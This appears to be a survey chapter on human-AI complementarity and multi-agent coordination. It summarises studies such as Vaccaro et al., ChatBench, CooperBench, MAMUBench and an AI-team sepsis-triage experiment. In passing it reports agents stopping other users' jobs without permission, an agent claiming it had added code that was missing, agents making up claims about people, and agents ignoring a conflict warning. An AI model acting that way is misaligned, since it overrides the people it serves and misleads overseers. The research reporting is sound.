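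The difference matters in practice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

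People did better with the AI in both tasks, but only the bird task shows complementarity. A company that tested only its staff, with and without the AI, would have seen a 14-point gain on hotel reviews but missed that the AI alone did 4 points better than staff working with it.

### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different kinds of score, they used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with an AI scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

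Pairs scored 0.27 below the better member when people chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 above when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The second figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which a person may supply, with a lot of routine detail that an AI can fill in.

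The result depended even more on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the pair beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. People who are good at a task are probably also good at judging when the AI is wrong, while weaker performers overrule it when they shouldn't. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

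These experiments may underestimate what practised users can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same studies and found that most gave people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. Human–AI pairs did somewhat better in studies where participants were told how their decisions had turned out, though the evidence is tentative.

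Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis did not use generative AI, but the same researchers have since synthesized experiments that did. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same as in 2024, with pairs scoring 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI working alone. The 0.35 gap is based on the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers.

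Pairs did better in the newer studies when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance, too few to show a clear effect. The newer result is only an association, since studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked the AI agents' work by hand on only 30 papers at each stage.

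### Counting the same evidence twice

A person and an AI that rely on the same facts are not independent sources, just as two people who have read the same newspaper article are not. A simple calculation shows how this can make the pair perform worse than its better member would alone.

Suppose a person and an AI both estimate the price of a house. The person's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_H=2$ and the AI's have $\sigma_A=1$, in units of, say, £10,000. If the person's estimate gets weight $w$ and the AI's gets $1-w$, the variance of the combined error is

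$$w^2\sigma_H^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_A^2+2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, the best weights are 0.2 for the person and 0.8 for the AI. The variance is then $0.16+0.64=0.8$, which is better than the AI's own variance of 1.

If the correlation is really 0.5, the same weights add $2\times0.2\times0.8\times1=0.32$, and the variance rises to 1.12. The pair is then worse than the AI alone, though still far better than the person, whose variance is 4. No choice of weights would make the pair better than the AI alone, because the best weight for the person's estimate at this correlation is zero.

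Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, build a model of the same mistake for yes-or-no decisions. The person and the AI each hold a number of clues, and the overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each of them adds up their clues into log-odds, $\ell_H$ and $\ell_A$, which are positive if "yes" is more likely and negative if "no" is. A person who ignores the overlap, an error called correlation neglect, answers "yes" when

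$$\ell_H+\beta\,\ell_A>0.$$

The number $\beta$ measures trust. At $\beta=1$ the person takes the AI's evidence at face value, and at lower values the person discounts it.

For example, suppose the person has ten equally strong clues, enough to be right 76.0% of the time, and the AI has five. The table shows how often the person is right with the AI's help if they ignore the overlap between the two sets of clues.

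| The AI's five clues | Full trust ($\beta=1$) | Half trust ($\beta=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| The person already has all of them | 74.9% | 75.6% |
| The person has none of them | 80.7% | 79.8% |

In the first row, the AI makes the person less accurate because half of the person's clues are counted twice. Trusting the AI less recovers more than half of the lost accuracy, but in the second row it wastes useful information. The right amount of trust therefore depends on how much the AI adds to what the person knows, as well as on its accuracy.

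Kong and colleagues also work out who should decide. Let $c$ be the AI's capability divided by the person's, which here is the ratio of their numbers of clues. If the person ignores the overlap, the pair is the best choice when $c$ lies between

$$1-\frac{2(1-\lambda)}{\beta}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{2\beta-1+\sqrt{(2\beta-1)^2+8\beta\lambda}}{4\beta\lambda}.$$

Below this range the person should work alone, and above it the AI should. With full trust and an overlap of one half, the range is 0 to 1.62. With an overlap of 0.9, it narrows to 0.80 to 1.07, so the two should work together only if they are about equally capable.

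*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a WebWire press release about the work, reports that a pair with a lot of overlap does worse than either member alone. However, under the formulas, if the person ignores the overlap completely, the pair can do worse than its better member but never worse than both. A person who knows the overlap and weights everything correctly never does worse for seeing the AI's evidence.

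### Estimates from recorded conversations

Kong and colleagues measured trust and overlap in real behaviour using data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which covers 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The participants used GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024. They were paid online workers in a controlled study, although Kong and colleagues call the settings "deployments".

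In the part of the study that Kong and colleagues analysed, people answered each question alone, stated their confidence, talked to the model and answered again. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Yet people gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 times the weight that an ideal reasoner would.

Both can be true because the AI's evidence was often very strong. When a model got a question right in every repeated trial, the researchers set its log-odds at 5.3. People who said they were very confident were right 78.7% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.3. Multiplying 5.3 by 0.285 gives 1.5, so even heavily discounted advice could outweigh a very confident person's opinion.

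People still lost accuracy by giving too little weight to the stronger model, GPT-4o. They were right 85.1% of the time, while the answers it recommended to them were right 88.4% of the time. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, people followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it 92% of the time would have raised their accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, people and the model's recommendations were about equally accurate (79.5% and 78.7%), and a similar rule would have lowered people's accuracy by 1.4 points. The rule used only the person's confidence and the model's average accuracy on the question, whereas people could read the model's reasoning and judge whether it made sense.

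The study provides good evidence that people trusted the AI too little, but much less evidence about double-counting, which remains mostly a theoretical explanation here. Kong and colleagues' preferred estimates of the overlap are only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. At the measured level of trust, the model predicts that a weak AI can harm a person who ignores the overlap only if the overlap is above 0.86. Two ways of estimating how well people allowed for overlap also gave very different answers.

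Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the same collection of conversations and reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-4o, that people using it did better than the model alone. The two studies define "the AI alone" differently. Riedl and Weidmann use the model's accuracy when it answers the questions without a person, which was 71%. Kong and colleagues use the accuracy of the answers it recommended during the conversations, excluding the 24% of cases in which it never settled on one. The person's questions and explanations may have contributed to those recommendations. A person who receives a clear recommendation from GPT-4o should usually accept it, but this doesn't mean that GPT-4o would have done as well without the conversation.

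Conversing with an AI seems to help people more than only seeing its advice. Riedl and Weidmann found that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. In a second data set, where 1,621 people could see the AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply, people with advice did worse than people without it on every item the AI got wrong.

An AI's own test score is also a poor guide to how useful it will be. Working alone, GPT-4o scored 32 points higher than Llama, but when each worked with people, the gap was only about 6 points. People's skill at working with an AI was only moderately correlated with their skill at working alone (0.34). The people who did best with the AI tended to write messages that took account of what it knew and could do. This is an association, and a language model scored the messages, so it doesn't prove that teaching people to write this way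 would help.

### Longer tasks with AI agents

Much real work involves many decisions and a product that both partners can change. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Like a human partner, the agent could send messages, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement.

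People working with the agent each produced 50% more advertisements than people working with another person, though a team of two people still produced about a third more in total than one person with an agent. Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI teams' texts were also more alike.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where the ads appeared 4.9 million times. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in clicks, cost per click or the time readers spent on the report. Ads with better text tended to get more clicks, but the human-AI teams' advantage in text was too small to make much difference overall.

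People with an AI partner also sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer edits to the text than people with a human partner. Task-focused messages were associated with better advertisements in human-AI teams, while friendly conversation was associated with higher output in human teams. The researchers did not randomly assign these communication styles, so the styles may not have caused the differences in quality and output.

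The results of this experiment show how far an agent can replace a human colleague, but they can't establish that a person and an agent do better together than apart, because neither the people nor the agent worked alone.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared a person and an AI agent working together with an agent working alone. It gives the person and the agent a shared workspace for planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, or analysing a table of data. Either partner can act or send a message at any time. The agent receives a notification when the shared work changes or a message arrives, and it can choose to wait.

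In the main study, 99 people completed 150 sessions with an agent based on GPT-4o. They then compared each result with one an autonomous agent had produced from their original request. They preferred the joint result for 86% of the trips, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the related-work sections.

Part of this advantage probably exists because the autonomous agent had only the first request, while the collaborating agent could learn more about what the person wanted. The person who judged the results had also helped to make one of them. The study had no condition in which people worked without an agent, so it doesn't test complementarity either.

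In tests with simulated users, the GPT-4o agent finished fewer travel plans when it worked with a user than when it worked alone. Alone, it finished 87% of the plans within the 30-step limit, and the finished plans had an average quality of 0.59 out of 1. With a simulated user, it finished 74%, with an average quality of 0.67. If unfinished plans count as zero, the averages are 0.52 alone and 0.49 together, so collaboration no longer has an advantage. Real users made sure that every task was finished, but Shao and colleagues still found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real users, such as agents that worked without telling the person what they were doing.

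Letting both partners act freely worked better than making them take turns. In a separate test, 20 professional travel planners and data analysts used the same agent both ways. In each of the two tasks, 70% of the comparisons favoured free interaction.

### When the AI alone is better

As AI improves, a person's judgement becomes harder to use profitably. In the house-price example, the person's estimate is useful only if

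$$\rho<\frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_H}.$$

With the original numbers, the correlation between their errors has to be below 0.5. If the AI's standard deviation falls to 0.5, the correlation has to be below 0.25. With independent errors and ideal weights, the person's estimate reduces the variance by 20% in the first case but only 6% in the second, though it takes the person just as long to produce.

It is also generous to assume that the person and the AI make independent errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and AI judgements may be correlated because both draw on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier version of Kong and colleagues' model. It concludes that the AI alone will eventually do better than the two together if the AI keeps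 improving and people don't get better at using it.

This is a good argument against having a person and an AI both answer every question and then combining their answers. It is a weaker argument against involving people at all, since an AI that is better on average may still be worse at some parts of a job. A person who checks only the cases where the AI tends to fail, or who supplies information it doesn't have, can help without reducing its accuracy elsewhere. The better results for pairs that divide the work support this. For a long task, asking which steps need a person is therefore more useful than asking whether the pair does better overall.

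Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) note that rare errors can be extremely harmful in areas such as radiology and bail decisions. Suppose each ordinary error does 1 unit of harm, and the AI makes such errors in 5% of cases and the pair in 6%. Once in 1,000 cases, the AI also makes a disastrous error that does 1,000 units of harm. The AI alone does an average of $0.05+1=1.05$ units of harm per case. If the person catches four out of five of the disastrous errors, the pair does an average of $0.06+0.2=0.26$ units.

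Other reasons for keeping a person involved are unrelated to performance. The law may not allow a machine to decide, or people may think it wrong to let one. The person may also want control over the outcome, as when an agent in *Collaborative Gym* asked whether to install software. If a person must be involved, the useful comparison is between the person with the AI and the person alone. On average, people have done better with the AI.

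A person who approves everything the AI proposes may satisfy a rule requiring human approval without checking anything. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that keeping a human "ceremonially" in the loop should not be the goal. Designers can test whether the person is checking by including cases where they know the AI is wrong and counting how many the person catches. They could also ask for the person's own judgement before showing the AI's, since people in Riedl and Weidmann's second data set did worse on cases where the AI was wrong once they had seen its advice.

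## Putting several agents to work for one person or many

A person with a large job can give it to one AI agent or divide it among several. When several people depend on the same budget or calendar, they can share one agent, called a coordinator, or each have their own. In a peer-to-peer team, each person's agent can message the others.

### What a team costs

One agent has the whole job in its context (the text a language model can take into account at once), so it doesn't have to explain its work to anyone. A team can do several things in parallel, but each member sees only part of the job and has to find out about the rest.

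The number of possible conversations grows quickly with team size. A team of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four agents and 120 for sixteen. *When Agents Coordinate*, a 2026 study of coding teams, found that after a burst of introductions, each agent regularly messages only about two to five others. In one set of runs, message growth levelled off between eight and sixteen agents. A more lasting problem was that dividing a program creates interfaces between its parts, and no agent took charge of some of them.

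A team of agents can still use many more tokens, the units of text that models read and write, than a single agent. In *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to build or repair ten programs. A single agent met 8% of the requirements and used 3.4 million tokens, while a team of eight met 16% but used 45 million. Another version of the team, in which a program rather than the language model chose each agent's next step, met 14% with 4.3 million tokens, so most of the extra token use came from the way the agents organised themselves.

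### Two agents in one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two coding agents could work on the same program without interfering with each other. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, the agents add different features and can't see each other's instructions. They work on separate copies of the program and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes.

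The features are compatible, because the researchers wrote one solution that includes all of them. But in 77% of the tasks, the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflict when merged, so the agents usually have to plan around each other's work.

In January 2026, pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at adding two features about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent adding both. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

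The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. These messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines successfully but never discussed the values their code would use, and the merged program failed.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the underlying causes:

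- In 42%, an agent had wrong expectations about its partner. For example, one agent heard exactly what its partner would add, then worked as if that code would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at particular lines and reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program.
- In 26%, the agents communicated poorly, as when one asked which approach the other preferred and got no answer.

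With only 50 cases, each share has a margin of error of 12 to 14 percentage points.

In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved 3 out of 10. Splitting these tasks between two workers therefore doesn't make them impossible.

### Newer models and better tools

The benchmark's own website, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5 in May.

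| Arrangement | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent adds both features | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two equal agents with shared version control | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| A lead and a member with a shared task list and notes | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The disadvantage of working as equals had shrunk from about half the success rate to 5 percentage points, and a team with a lead did better than one agent. However, both the model and the tools had changed. In January, agents could only send messages, whereas the GPT-5.5 agents could also fetch each other's code through git, a version control system. In a separate CooperBench run on 50 tasks, pairs solved 13 when they could only send messages and 28 when they shared git, while one agent solved 24. Better tools can remove much of the gap. A newer model doesn't always do so, since Du and colleagues report that two equal agents based on Claude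 Opus 4.6 solved 13 of 47 tasks, while one agent solved 26.

The lead helped mainly by combining the two features and rerunning the tests. Without a lead, no agent had this job. If the two sets of changes conflicted, the test used only the first agent's work, which lacked the second feature. In 32% of pairs, both agents submitted identical code, which CooperBench attributes to agents copying each other's changes until one feature was lost. The lead took about two minutes to integrate the work after the other agent had finished, which made this arrangement the slowest.

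Shared notes and task lists also helped. The full team succeeded on 31 of 50 tasks, compared with 15 without the notes and 20 without the task list, though a few runs were missing from those two tests. The lead's advantage over one agent is less certain, because CooperBench found 29 successes for the team and 28 for one agent when using different agent software.

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. Du and colleagues found problems in 183 of the 652 tasks. In one, the instructions used the name "compress" for a setting, but the hidden tests used "compression". Without those 183 tasks, GPT-5.5's success rates rise to 66% for one agent, 59% for equal partners and 74% for a team with a lead, and the ranking stays the same.

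Du and colleagues also tested their own system, Relic, in which agents propose rules after repeated problems and the software enforces the rules they adopt. For example, a rule can block a change to a shared interface until another agent has reviewed it. On the 47 tasks where all the agents used Opus 4.6, Relic raised the number solved by equal partners from 13 to 28, about the same as the single agent's 26. Relic's headline score of 79% on the full benchmark is harder to interpret because the systems it beat used GPT-5.5 and the researchers identified the faulty tasks while running Relic. With those tasks included, Relic scored about the same as the GPT-5.5 team with a lead, 63.0% against 63.5%.

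### An agent for each person

The two agents in CooperBench work toward one finished program. Agents that serve different people may also have to decide whose request comes first. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this problem in 77 scenarios, 74 of which form the MAMUBench benchmark. They compared a coordinator with a peer-to-peer team and with a silent team, whose agents could not message each other directly. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.

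| What the users share | Measure of success | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of changes released, compared with the best possible plan | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen on time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

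In the fourth environment, agents arranged group meals and trips. Coordinators honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as peer-to-peer teams.

Between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget, and each asked an agent to run a set of jobs overnight. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. The researchers mentioned deadlines and consequences but didn't rank their jobs against anyone else's, so the agents had to work out which jobs mattered most.

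Splitting a token budget evenly among jobs can be wasteful. In a simplified example, four jobs need 50 million tokens each and the budget is 100 million. Giving each job 25 million finishes none of them, while giving two jobs 50 million each finishes those two. Some jobs in the experiment earned partial credit, but larger teams still lost points by using tokens on work they never finished.

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Silent teams did even worse than peer-to-peer teams, and silent teams using Opus 5 reached only 7% of the best possible value.

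Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about 4 to 7 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group score can hide treatment that the affected users would reasonably resent.

In the software queue, four users each wanted a fix released before a deadline, but there wasn't enough time to test all four. In one scenario, the fixes needed 130 minutes of testing and only 105 were available, so the best plan was to drop the least important one. Coordinators nearly always released fixes in order of value, but in teams the more valuable of any two released fixes went first only 19–49% of the time.

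At the clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients when the calendar was full, which meant rebooking a patient who had a routine appointment. In half the scenarios, the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls.

Missing information was only part of the problem. In 57% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to see one of these patients on time, the agent handling the case already had all the facts. The agents often booked a later day to avoid moving anyone. Direct messages didn't help much, and Opus 5 teams that couldn't send them did better than teams that could (81% against 70% in the runs that both completed). Agents without direct messages could still read each other's notes on patients.

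In tests where agents arranged group meals and trips, one user in each group had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. Someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the final order, but it reached that agent's context before the order went through only 47–67% of the time. Agents honoured the request 56–68% of the time if they had seen it and 19–36% if they hadn't. A language model that checked the transcripts found at least one made-up claim about a person in more than half of the runs with Claude teams.

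### Three rules for a team

Paliskara and colleagues' attempts to fix these failures suggest a procedure:

1. Name who makes the final decision, and say what that agent should try to achieve.
2. State the priorities in order, including what to drop if there isn't room for everything.
3. Make agents read their messages before they take a step that affects everyone.

None of these rules worked everywhere.

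| Rule | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Name who decides | Adding a lead improved Claude teams of every size in the computing task. | In the hardest queue scenario, a lead without guidance cut Opus 5's score from 65% to 38%. Letting only a lead place group orders did no better than running the task again. |
| State priorities | A lead told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator with 4 and 8 users. In the queue, a stated order and a lead who dropped the last fix raised Claude teams to 97%. | The lead did not beat the coordinator with 16 users. In the hardest queue scenario, Sonnet 5 agents that knew only the order reached 67%, but 95% when also told to drop the last fix. |
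| Read messages first | When software blocked group orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% in plain reruns. | Some runs still failed. In the clinic, agents often had the facts but didn't act on them. |

In the clinic, agents needed more specific instructions. Paliskara and colleagues told them not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. Opus 5 teams improved from 70.5% to 95.3%, above their coordinator's 84.3%. This shows that much of the team's apparent coordination problem was an unclear booking policy. The coordinator's score comes from the original experiment, so the comparison doesn't show that a team is better than a coordinator with the same instructions.

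The queue comparison has a similar weakness because the coordinator didn't receive the stated order. Most of the improved teams also played each scenario only five times.

Rules that software enforces seem more reliable than written advice. In the group-order task, Claude teams with written rules against overriding others and ordering too early still performed well below the coordinator. Du and colleagues tested new teams with and without rules that earlier teams had developed. The new teams passed 25% of tests without the rules, 35% with a written copy and 41% when the software also enforced them. In the clinic, however, written instructions were enough.

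A coordinator is the best starting point when one agent is allowed to see everyone's requests. Users may have good reasons to refuse this, such as privacy, and agents from different organisations may have no lead agent in common. In those cases, the shared calendar, queue or ordering system is the natural place to enforce the rules.

### When adding agents helps

Teams are most useful when a job splits into parts that members can do separately. Researchers at Google and MIT compared single agents with several kinds of team. According to The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*, teams with a central lead did 81% better than one agent on financial analysis, where members could separately study sales, costs and the market. Every kind of team did 39–70% worse than one agent on Minecraft crafting plans, because each step changed the materials available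 for the next. For the same number of tokens, single agents completed about three times as many tasks as teams with a central lead.

The researchers also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents may hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. *AgentRadio* (2026) repeats this threshold from a later version of the study, which covered 260 configurations. The threshold isn't firm, since GPT-5.5 succeeded on 56% of CooperBench tasks when working alone and did somewhat better with a lead and a partner.

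How the job is divided may matter more. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) compared two ways to split programming projects. Giving agents different files raised the share of tests passed from 56.8% to 57.7% but cost 44% more than using one agent, because the agents wrote interfaces that didn't fit together. Keeping closely connected code with the same agent raised the share to 68.1%, took 45% less time and cost 28% less.

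Several small teams can also be better than one large team. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared ways of using up to 100 agents and found that, beyond a certain team size, adding another team worked better than adding members. The best team size depended on the task. On one problem, a single team of 100 did much worse than smaller teams. On another, two teams of 50 both earned a perfect score, while twenty teams of five did no better than agents working independently.

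### Whether coordination is a separate skill

Khatua and colleagues argue that coding agents lack social intelligence, not coding ability. Their best evidence is that pairs of agents failed about half the time even when each agent could add its own feature alone. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), they describe an agent that acknowledged a warning that its edit would cause a conflict, then made the edit anyway. They recommend training that rewards coordination.

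Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler task. They made two copies of a maze and hid a different half of the squares in each. Either one agent received both copies, or two agents received one each and had to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models, mostly from 2025, did worse in pairs than alone. This comparison is fairer than giving the single agent a complete map, because the single agent also has to combine the two partial maps. In one failure, an agent gave positions as row and column while its partner read them as column and row. Starting the conversation with a stronger model and then switching to a weaker one closed much of the gap.

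General ability still helps agents coordinate. Larger models and those that reason before answering tended to do better in the maze pairs, although there were exceptions. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that turning off reasoning hurt both coordination and ordinary progress in two models. Turning off communication mainly hurt coordination, so coordination and general ability overlap but aren't the same.

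A gap between one agent and a team may also reflect what the agents know. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gave agents contradictory requests for the same program, along with the tests their code had to pass. One agent with both requests succeeded 98% of the time, while two agents that didn't know about each other succeeded 38% of the time. The two agents had no reason to expect a partner, and no social skill could have revealed one. In the version without those tests, letting the second agent continue from the first one's code closed much of the gap at a similar cost. Taking turns would be impractical with hundreds of agents.

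*Sanzaru* (2026) shows that the gap between a team and a single fully informed agent depends on the task. Three GPT-5.6 Luna agents, each with part of the information, defused a simulated device in 50% of games, compared with 92% for one agent with all of it. The gap was 72 percentage points in one type of puzzle. In another, the team and the single agent both succeeded 44% of the time, so better teamwork may not have helped there.

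The same model can also look good or bad at coordination depending on the test. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) notes that GPT-5.4 had scored low on coordination in another benchmark. But when agents could leave results in a shared store, it contributed its half in 48 of 50 runs and used another agent's result in every run, without being told to cooperate. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, depended more on instructions. Without a general description of the workflow, three quarters of its agents found the store empty and never added their own result. In a different kind of test, Chirra and colleagues found that coding agents wrote game policies that worked well with unfamiliar partners.

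These results support the more modest claim that coordination requires some abilities that a test of one agent doesn't measure, such as keeping track of a partner's changes and agreeing on a shared description. But a low team score alone doesn't show that a model lacks these abilities. Researchers also need to give a single agent the same scattered information and check whether a shared workspace or a clear rule closes the gap.

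## Judging what coordination failures mean for safety

When two coding agents overwrite each other's work, their users may lose a few hours. The same kind of failure is more serious if the agents drive cars or decide which patients to treat. Agents can also do harm by cooperating too well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies these failures by the agents' objectives and by whether other people want the agents to cooperate.

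| Failure | The agents' goals | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They fail to act together |
| Conflict | Partly different | They reach a result that some of them could have improved on without hurting the others |
| Collusion | The same or partly different | They cooperate where they should compete or check each other |

The division leaves out harm that one agent could do alone, for example by misjudging what its user wants.

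Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They think conflict and collusion could get worse, because those failures come from the agents' incentives, and a more capable agent can act on its incentives more effectively.

### Cars that misread people

Drivers nearly always share the goal of avoiding a crash, so their failures are mostly miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers chose the clashing rules, so the failure rate can't be used to estimate how often this would happen on real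 roads. But each model followed its own rule correctly, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a freeway while others cleared debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo taxi edged toward a gap beside the patrol cars, hesitated, and rejoined the line after officers closed the gap. That month, California regulators barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing several incidents. On 20 November, the company issued recalls over how its cars behaved around closed freeway lanes and at junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles and that some cars had failed to stay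 stopped when police signalled them to.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that he had never heard of this police manoeuvre when he first met it on a California freeway, but he stayed behind the patrol car because he could guess what the officer wanted. A new rule can handle this manoeuvre, but the cars will keep meeting situations that no rule covers. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) had used a very similar example in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the agenda that gave the field its name, when they asked whether a driverless car would understand a police officer waving it through a junction.

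### When nobody in the team is responsible

Agents can share a goal, do their own parts well and still produce something unsafe. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked both a single agent and a team with a project manager and eight coders to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than \$1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost \$4,000 and discharging one cost \$500.

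No program could meet both goals on the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 people. Even without a single false alarm, the average cost in dollars would be

$$\frac{27\times4000+73\times500}{100}=1445.$$

The agents therefore had to decide which goal mattered more. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

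Across five Claude models, single agents scored about 24 percentage points higher than teams. The gap was 59 points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model. It was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. A 59-point gap means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sick patients than the single agent's did.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people failing to step in because others could. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, discovered that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. The single agent's estimated advantage fell from 24.1 points to 18.4 once the analysis accounted for testing, to 16.8 with discovery added, and to 3.9 with attempted fixes added. Together, these behaviours account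 for 84% of the advantage. Agents in teams often saw a harmful result but left it alone because it lay outside their part of the job.

This analysis shows where the gap arises more clearly than why. A team that tries to catch more sick patients will usually catch more, so the link between attempted fixes and higher scores is unsurprising. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each program's final score, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. The researchers' experiments with different ways of organising the team provide stronger evidence.

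| Arrangement | Points gained over an ordinary team | Points left after accounting for testing, discovery and fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for making the whole program safe and could change anyone's code. The safety document was a set of requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Only the two together reliably brought every model's team up to the level of a single agent. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program or discovered harm, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the job. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably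 help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

A higher safety score isn't always better in this task, because a program that treats everyone would score 100% but cost \$4,000 per patient. The researchers therefore used the single agent's choice as their standard.

The evidence from their other tasks is weaker. In one, agents wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. Teams did 12 to 17 points worse than single agents with four of the models but only 3 points worse with Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap in the sepsis task. Testing, discovery and fixes consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The task's safety goal of at most 5% misinformation was also impossible to meet, because only 45 articles were accurate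 and any list of 50 had to include at least five false ones, or 10%.

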